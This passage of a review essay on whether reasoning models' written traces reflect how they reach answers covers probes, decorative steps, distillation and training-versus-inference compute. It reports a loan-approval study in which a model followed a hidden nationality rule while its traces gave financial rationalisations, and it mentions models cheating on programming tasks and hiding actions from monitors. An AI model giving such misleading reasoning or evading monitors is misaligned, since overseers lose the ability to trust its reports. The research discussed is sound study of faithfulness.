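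The experiments ran DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are graduate-level science. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, while the outside reader caught up later. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

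The table shows how far apart the probe and the reader were in their rates of improvement. Zero means that they improved equally fast.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 and only moderate for gpt-oss.

One easy question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual choice a probability of over 90% from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe's top answer was at first based on Python 2, and it changed at around the point where R1 wrote about the difference between the versions.

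An early probe reading indicates the model's likely answer, which is sometimes wrong, but stopping once the probe is confident reduces accuracy only slightly. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. With a threshold of 80%, they saved half the tokens on GPQA-Diamond with the same relative loss of accuracy. So even on hard questions, much of the trace came after the model could have stopped.

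They also counted moments of backtracking, realisation and reconsideration in R1's traces on the easier test. These made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. In the abstract, they write that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, which overstates a roughly twofold difference. The moments also didn't reliably come just before or after a shift. They are more common when the model is uncertain, but a reader can't infer from a single "wait" that anything has changed.

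### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, make the model answer straight after it, and measure the change in the probability of the model's original final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

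The second measurement is included because a trace often states a result more than once, and altering one copy may have no effect while another is intact.

On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's written steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of those from NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model was checking its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

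This method probably counts some necessary steps as decorative, because it makes the model answer too soon. In the earlier example of five objects and a series of swaps, a model that has written only the first new arrangement can't name the final one. Altering that line would barely change the probability of the right answer, even though every later line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps tend to score higher.

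Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps from finished traces largely preserved accuracy. That is weak evidence too, since the remaining steps may contain results that the model worked out in the deleted ones. A better test is whether a model can learn to do without such steps. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH, and its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. About a third of what the model used to write was therefore unnecessary on these problems. Zhao and colleagues report the reduction as 66%, but their own token counts give 33%.

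### How reinforcement learning can leave useless text behind

GRPO doesn't identify which steps in a solution helped, so a useless sentence can survive training if it appears equally often in correct and wrong solutions and developers don't reward brevity. If it appears more often in correct solutions, it becomes more common even if it didn't help produce them. Useless text that survives this way is called vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

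*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, shows that a trace can fail to give the real reason for an answer. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications. The model had to write out its reasoning before approving or rejecting each one. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. Its traces mentioned nationality about as often as before training (43.9%, up from 42.8%), but never gave it as a reason.

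The traces gave reasons based on the applicant's finances instead. In two applications that were identical except for nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The traces called this shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

The training method can explain this. GRPO compared eight responses to the same application. For a Canadian, responses that stressed the applicant's strengths usually ended in approval and earned the reward, so favourable arguments for Canadians became more likely. A response that openly approved someone for being Canadian would have earned the same reward, but the model almost never wrote one, so training had nothing to reinforce. Experiments with other rules, such as ones based on age or income, fit this explanation. The model cited the relevant attribute more often after training if citing it had tended to go with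 correct answers before, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones.

The traces did affect the model's recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model give a new recommendation after the old trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Yet when the model had to answer without any trace, it still mostly followed the hidden rule. The model can go straight from nationality to a decision, but if a finished argument comes first, its decision usually matches the argument, so the trace can change the answer without improving it.

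In a follow-up, the researchers switched the nationality, deleted the second half of each trace and let the model continue. Only about 37% of the recommendations stayed the same. The reasoning the model added usually led back to the rule.

These results come from one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. The rule also depends on only one word in the application, so it is very easy to follow without writing anything down.

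### Chess moves that don't follow from the reasoning

The training that comes before reinforcement learning can affect whether a model's trace matches its answer afterward. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess positions. They trained one on a dataset called Best Move, to give the best move immediately. They trained the other on Best Line, to give the best sequence of four to six moves, counting both players, and estimate how it would change the evaluation of the position. Both versions also trained on a small amount of other chess data. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on four tasks, such as choosing a move or listing the legal ones.

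The two versions ended up about equally strong. But according to gpt-oss-120b, which was used to judge whether the traces supported the final answers, the Best Move version became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, often playing good moves that had little to do with its written reasoning. The Best Line version's reasoning mostly continued to match its moves, and its training was more stable.

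Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move version had learned to find strong moves internally but not to explain them, so its traces may rationalise a choice it has effectively already made. It improved without writing longer traces, which fits this account. The other version was trained on the Best Line data to write down the moves that justify a choice.

The judge checked only whether the reasoning agreed with the move, not whether the model used it to choose the move. The loan traces would have passed this test, since they always supported the decision that followed. The study also covers just one starting model, but it shows that the effect of rewarding answers on the quality of traces varies. In chess, reinforcement learning reduced the rate of false statements in the reasoning, although the reward did not depend on the reasoning's accuracy. On mazes with random walls,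 it made valid traces much rarer.

### Where a model can't do without its trace

Many of these mismatches come from tasks that a model can do in a single pass, such as recalling a nationality or a definition, or playing a chess move that fine-tuning taught it to produce immediately. Several researchers therefore argue that traces are most informative on tasks that a model can't do without them. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to carry its intermediate results through the text, where a reader may find them.

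The theorems on serial computation support this, and so do two experimental results. Accuracy collapsed when He and colleagues removed traces from models tracking objects. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the probe found no early answer, and its accuracy rose in step with the reader's. According to *Do models say what they learn?*, Baker and colleagues found that models which learned complicated ways of cheating on programming tasks typically described the plan in their traces. Such a plan takes several steps, unlike the loan rule. Brauer and colleagues cite similar work by Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to hide their actions from a monitor unless they get substantial help.

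The argument has a gap, though, because a model may need to write some text without needing its meaning. The maze models did much better with traces than without, but traces from the wrong mazes worked about as well as traces from the right ones. Even when a model needs the content, people may be unable to read it, as with the special tokens for multiplication. A trace in plain English is easier to follow, but rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep the model using words in their usual senses.

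Which tasks require a trace also depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it, the probe generally found the answer to a recall question earlier in the larger models. Without a trace or filler, Claude 3 Haiku solved 9.7% of Greenblatt's competition problems and Opus 4.5 solved 45.2%. A later model may not need the written steps that an earlier one needed to solve the same problem, and its trace would then be a less reliable guide to how it got the answer.

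## Whether reasoning happens in training or at inference

The view that inference only reveals reasoning created in training rests on a simple argument:

1. A model's weights stay fixed at inference.
2. Everything the model writes follows from its weights, the prompt and chance.
3. The weights got their reasoning habits from reinforcement learning.
4. So the reasoning took place in training, and inference only brings it to the surface.

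A model's weights usually stay fixed in ordinary use. The second premise is also true, if the prompt includes the output of the model's tools. The third is only partly true. Many base models already checked their work and backtracked, often because of mid-training data. Reinforcement learning made these habits more frequent and better timed, and in the rewriting game it also produced shortcuts that weren't in the earlier data.

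Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that training helps determine what the model will write, not that the reasoning has already taken place. To reach that conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that if earlier events fix the outcome of a process, the process took place during those events.

Another problem with the argument is that in RLVR the model's weights are fixed while it writes its practice solutions, just as they are at inference. If the model reasons at all during this training, it does so while sampling, and it goes through the same kind of process when someone uses it later. Anyone who says the reasoning happens only in training has to explain why writing a solution counts as reasoning only when a weight update follows.

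### A chess engine and long division

A chess engine's program is complete before the game starts. Many engines have an opening book, a table of prepared moves. While the game stays in the book, the engine only looks up the results of earlier analysis. Once the game leaves the book, the engine searches positions that may be new to it. The program determines how the engine searches, but the search takes place during the game, and the engine usually plays worse if it has to stop early, so the extra premise is false.

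Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this effect in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, then had some of them play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. With the same weights, a network played substantially better when it searched more.

The comparison with language models is limited because programmers wrote the engine's search and know what each step does, whereas a model's trace can contain useless steps or even, as in the maze experiments, steps that belong to another problem. The engine shows that a fixed program can do new work when it runs, but it doesn't show that a particular trace records such work.

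A person who learned long division at school and now divides 7,391 by 23 is a closer comparison:

1. 23 goes into 73 three times, leaving 4.
2. Bring down the 9. 23 goes into 49 twice, leaving 3.
3. Bring down the 1. 23 goes into 31 once, leaving 8.

A person doing long division learned the method and the multiplication facts at school, but does the division when given the problem. Asked for 7 × 8, the same person would probably just recall the answer. A person's brain changes during the exercise, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during inference, but someone who forgot the exercise a minute later would still have done the division. In *What is AI reasoning?*, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) call reasoning a "learnable rule-based process". On that definition, a model can learn the rules during training and carry out the process at inference.

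### Compiling reasoning into retrieval

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, defend a stronger version of the view, which doesn't depend on the faulty inference. They regard language models as performing "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and describe post-training as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". It works like this:

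1. A model generates candidate solutions, and a verifier, such as a program that checks answers, tests them.
2. At first the model is rarely right, so most of the work falls to the verifier.
3. Training on the verifier's verdicts makes correct guesses more likely, so the model depends less on the verifier.
4. The improved model now produces an occasional correct guess on harder problems, which gives the verifier something to select, and the cycle repeats.

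They connect this with a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that intelligence consists of moving the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part. On their account, a reasoning model is a better generator because a larger share of its guesses are correct.

Most of this is well supported, and the need for an occasional correct guess follows directly from how GRPO works. The word "retrieval" is doubtful, though. Models tracking five objects can't be retrieving whole solutions. With 60 possible rearrangements at each step, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁶ different series of 32 rearrangements, so practically every test series is new. Yet He and colleagues' models usually named the final arrangement correctly when they could write out their traces.

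Retrieval could instead mean recalling a suitable next step. That fits these models much better, but a long chain of recalled steps is a computation, just as long division is a chain of recalled multiplication facts. The word "compiling" also implies computation at inference, because a compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and the machine still has to run it on each new input.

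### Problems longer or stranger than those in training

If post-training turns reasoning into retrieval, a model should do worse on problems unlike those it trained on. Kambhampati and colleagues say that when a model is trained on problems of a certain size, its guesses quickly get worse on larger ones. A model should also do worse when a familiar problem is worded in an unfamiliar way.

They tested the effect of wording with Blocksworld, in which the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems, with different names for the objects and actions. Each score in the table is out of 600 problems.

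| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 42.6% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Changing the names roughly halved the two reasoning models' scores, even though the logic of the problems stayed the same. This is good evidence that these models relied on familiar wording. But the older models solved almost none of the renamed problems, so the reasoning models must also have gained something that doesn't depend on the names.

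*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) extended the test to 110 larger Blocksworld problems, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that reasoning models still have trouble with larger problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired o1 with an outside verifier on hard planning problems, which further improved o1's accuracy. If training had compiled the verifier into the model completely, adding one at inference would have made no difference. Kambhampati and colleagues accordingly say training compiles the verifier's signal only "partially".

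These scores come from the first generation of reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* also argues that individual failures can't prove that a model lacks the ability to reason. Even a model with a sound method will fail on long problems if it makes occasional slips. With 99% accuracy on each step, it would solve 82% of 20-step problems but only 37% of 100-step ones. Measuring the error rate per step would be more informative. If that rate stays constant on problems larger than those in training, the model is applying a method with occasional slips. If it jumps, the model has probably gone beyond what it learned.

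Experiments in which researchers controlled the training problems support the prediction better for unfamiliar methods than for moderate increases in length. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model solved most equation systems that were more complex than any in its training. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine pairs of functions and could then often combine three. Both results are evidence against a rapid loss of ability on larger problems. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models never acquired a method that was missing from their fine-tuning data, however much they practised on longer problems.

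### Thinking as policy improvement

In Hanna and Corrado's account, *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), the useful work happens at run time. Model-free reinforcement learning, which includes RLVR, teaches an agent which actions lead to reward without teaching it to predict its environment. Hanna and Corrado ask when this training will lead an agent to think before it acts.

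The thought MDP extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It adds thought actions, which bring no reward and change only the agent's thought state. For a language model, the thought state is the text written so far that doesn't count towards the graded answer.

Thinking also delays reward, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. An optimal agent therefore never thinks. If it would choose the right action after $k$ thoughts, it could choose that action immediately and avoid the discount of $\gamma^k$.

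An agent that isn't yet optimal can benefit from thinking. Hanna and Corrado prove that a step of training replaces an action with a thought only if

$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau)$$

where $v$ is the reward the agent can expect, $s$ is the state of the outside world, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the thought states before and after the thought. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an agent expects a reward of 0.30 if it acts now and 0.80 if it acts after one thought. The thought is worthwhile, because 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. If a second thought would raise the expected reward only to 0.85, the agent should stop after the first, because 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 is less than 0.80.

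They therefore interpret a thought as a step of policy improvement, where the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training improves the rule itself, while a thought improves the choice in the current situation without changing the rule.

A small example connects this with Kambhampati and colleagues' account. An agent stands on a line of ten positions with a goal at one end. Before training, it always walks away from the goal in its initial thought state and towards it in a second thought state. After one round of training, the agent switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is near the goal. After ten, it never switches, because training has compiled the benefit of the thought into its immediate choices.

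A language model can't always reach that final stage. The result about optimal agents assumes that a policy can represent the best action for every state, but a transformer of fixed depth can't do arbitrarily long serial calculations in one pass. For calculations too long for one pass, training can improve the written steps but can't remove the need for them. Hanna and Corrado leave the study of agents with limited capacity to future work.

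Researchers tested whether language models benefit from the right thought state by having 11 models add five four-digit numbers. Without written steps, the models were right at most 7.2% of the time. When the researchers put correct partial sums in the prompt, the models scored between 28.5% and 96.1%, but they only had to do the last addition, such as 20,018 + 6,850. The test shows that correct partial sums help models reach the answer, but it doesn't show that the models would produce those sums on their own.

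A second experiment tested whether training leads an agent to use thoughts on its own. In a 5 × 5 grid, a small transformer learned to imitate an agent that wrote "A" before heading for the bottom right corner and "B" before heading for the top left. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. The pretrained agent that could write the letters learned this much faster than one that couldn't, and agents without pretraining never learned it. The successful agent wrote "A", went to the first corner, wrote "B" and went to the second.

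Pretraining supplied both skills, reinforcement learning taught the agent to use them in order, and the letters triggered them at run time. Writing "A" only selects a behaviour the agent already has, without working anything out. Hanna and Corrado describe thinking in general as a choice between these existing "sub-policies". That description suits a cue like "Alright" better than a partial sum, which carries a new result into the next step. A language model has a different thought state for every text it could write, so saying that its policy already contains the right behaviour for each one is much like saying that a calculator already contains every product it can compute.

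### How training and inference compute trade off

If inference only displayed finished reasoning, extra computation at inference couldn't make up for less training. In Hex, it can. On a 9 × 9 board, Jones found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. For a given playing strength, this means roughly

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

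because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. A hundred times as much training would replace about 225 times as much search, until the search shrinks to a single node. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, having thought of computation during play as much cheaper than training. The explanation Jones then suggests is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all positions.

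The best-known curves for language models come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of computation, for both reinforcement learning and inference. Ord compares the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). A hundredfold increase in inference computation raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

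That number is very rough. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more training. On a later OpenAI chart, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that these slopes come from a few data points on charts without full scales, and that better training methods can change them. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

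Ord also argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer traces. The evidence is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. The reasoning model was only slightly better at the same output length, but much better when it wrote about 30 times as much.

This doesn't cleanly separate the effects of training and inference. Ord attributes the model's ability to use such long traces to reinforcement learning. Separating the effects would also require the older model's score with traces 30 times as long. Experiments that forced models to keep writing suggest that the older model would gain little from the extra length. If so, most of the improvement depends on having both the training and the longer traces. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds a similar interaction in a simplified mathematical model,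 where more training can make additional inference-time attempts more effective.

Training can also reduce how much a model needs to write. According to Ord, o3 received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same performance. Epoch AI reports a larger reduction on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score roughly 27%, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Each token cost more, so the price fell only about threefold. The models may differ in size and in every stage of training, so the reduction can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

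If a model writes fewer tokens, it could be doing more in each pass or wasting fewer tokens. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. This length has been growing about half as fast as in an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning, where it doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. So some work seems to be moving into single passes, but more slowly than models are improving overall.

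Developers can make a similar trade when they choose a model's size. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied 106 pretrained models with up to 901 million parameters. With a fixed budget for inference, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts at each problem. Taking this into account, they found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They measured pass@k, so the extra attempts help only if someone can pick out a correct answer. The study concerns pretraining and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

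### Distilling long traces into short ones

Distillation can move work from inference into training. One model solves problems with long written reasoning, and another learns to reach the same answers with less of it. Tang and colleagues did this in Ring-Zero's second stage.

A student model may simply recall the answer to a question that was in its distillation data, so for such questions the view that inference only reveals earlier reasoning is nearly right. But that reasoning took place during the teacher's inference, when it wrote its trace.

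On a new question, the student has to apply what it learned, but it can skip redundant steps and those it can now carry out within a single pass. It still has to write down intermediate results if a serial calculation is too long for the network's layers. Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability. Distillation could explain both observations if it partly replaced a general method with remembered answers. Comparing teacher and student on problems longer than any in the distillation data would test that explanation.

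### Updating the weights while solving a problem

A system could also change its weights while it works on a problem. It might write easier versions of the problem, attempt them, grade the attempts, update its weights and then return to the original problem. The argument from fixed weights wouldn't apply to such a system, because training would happen during inference.

Jones's distinction between improving one decision and improving all of them helps to classify this case. If the system discards the update after answering, the changed weights have served only one problem, so the update belongs to inference. If the system keeps the update, it will also handle later problems differently, so the update belongs to training.

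Such a system would also need a reward that doesn't require an answer key. A proof checker could supply it for formal proofs. For other problems, the system could reward the most common answer among its attempts. This worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But if the most common answer to a problem is wrong, each update would make that answer more likely.
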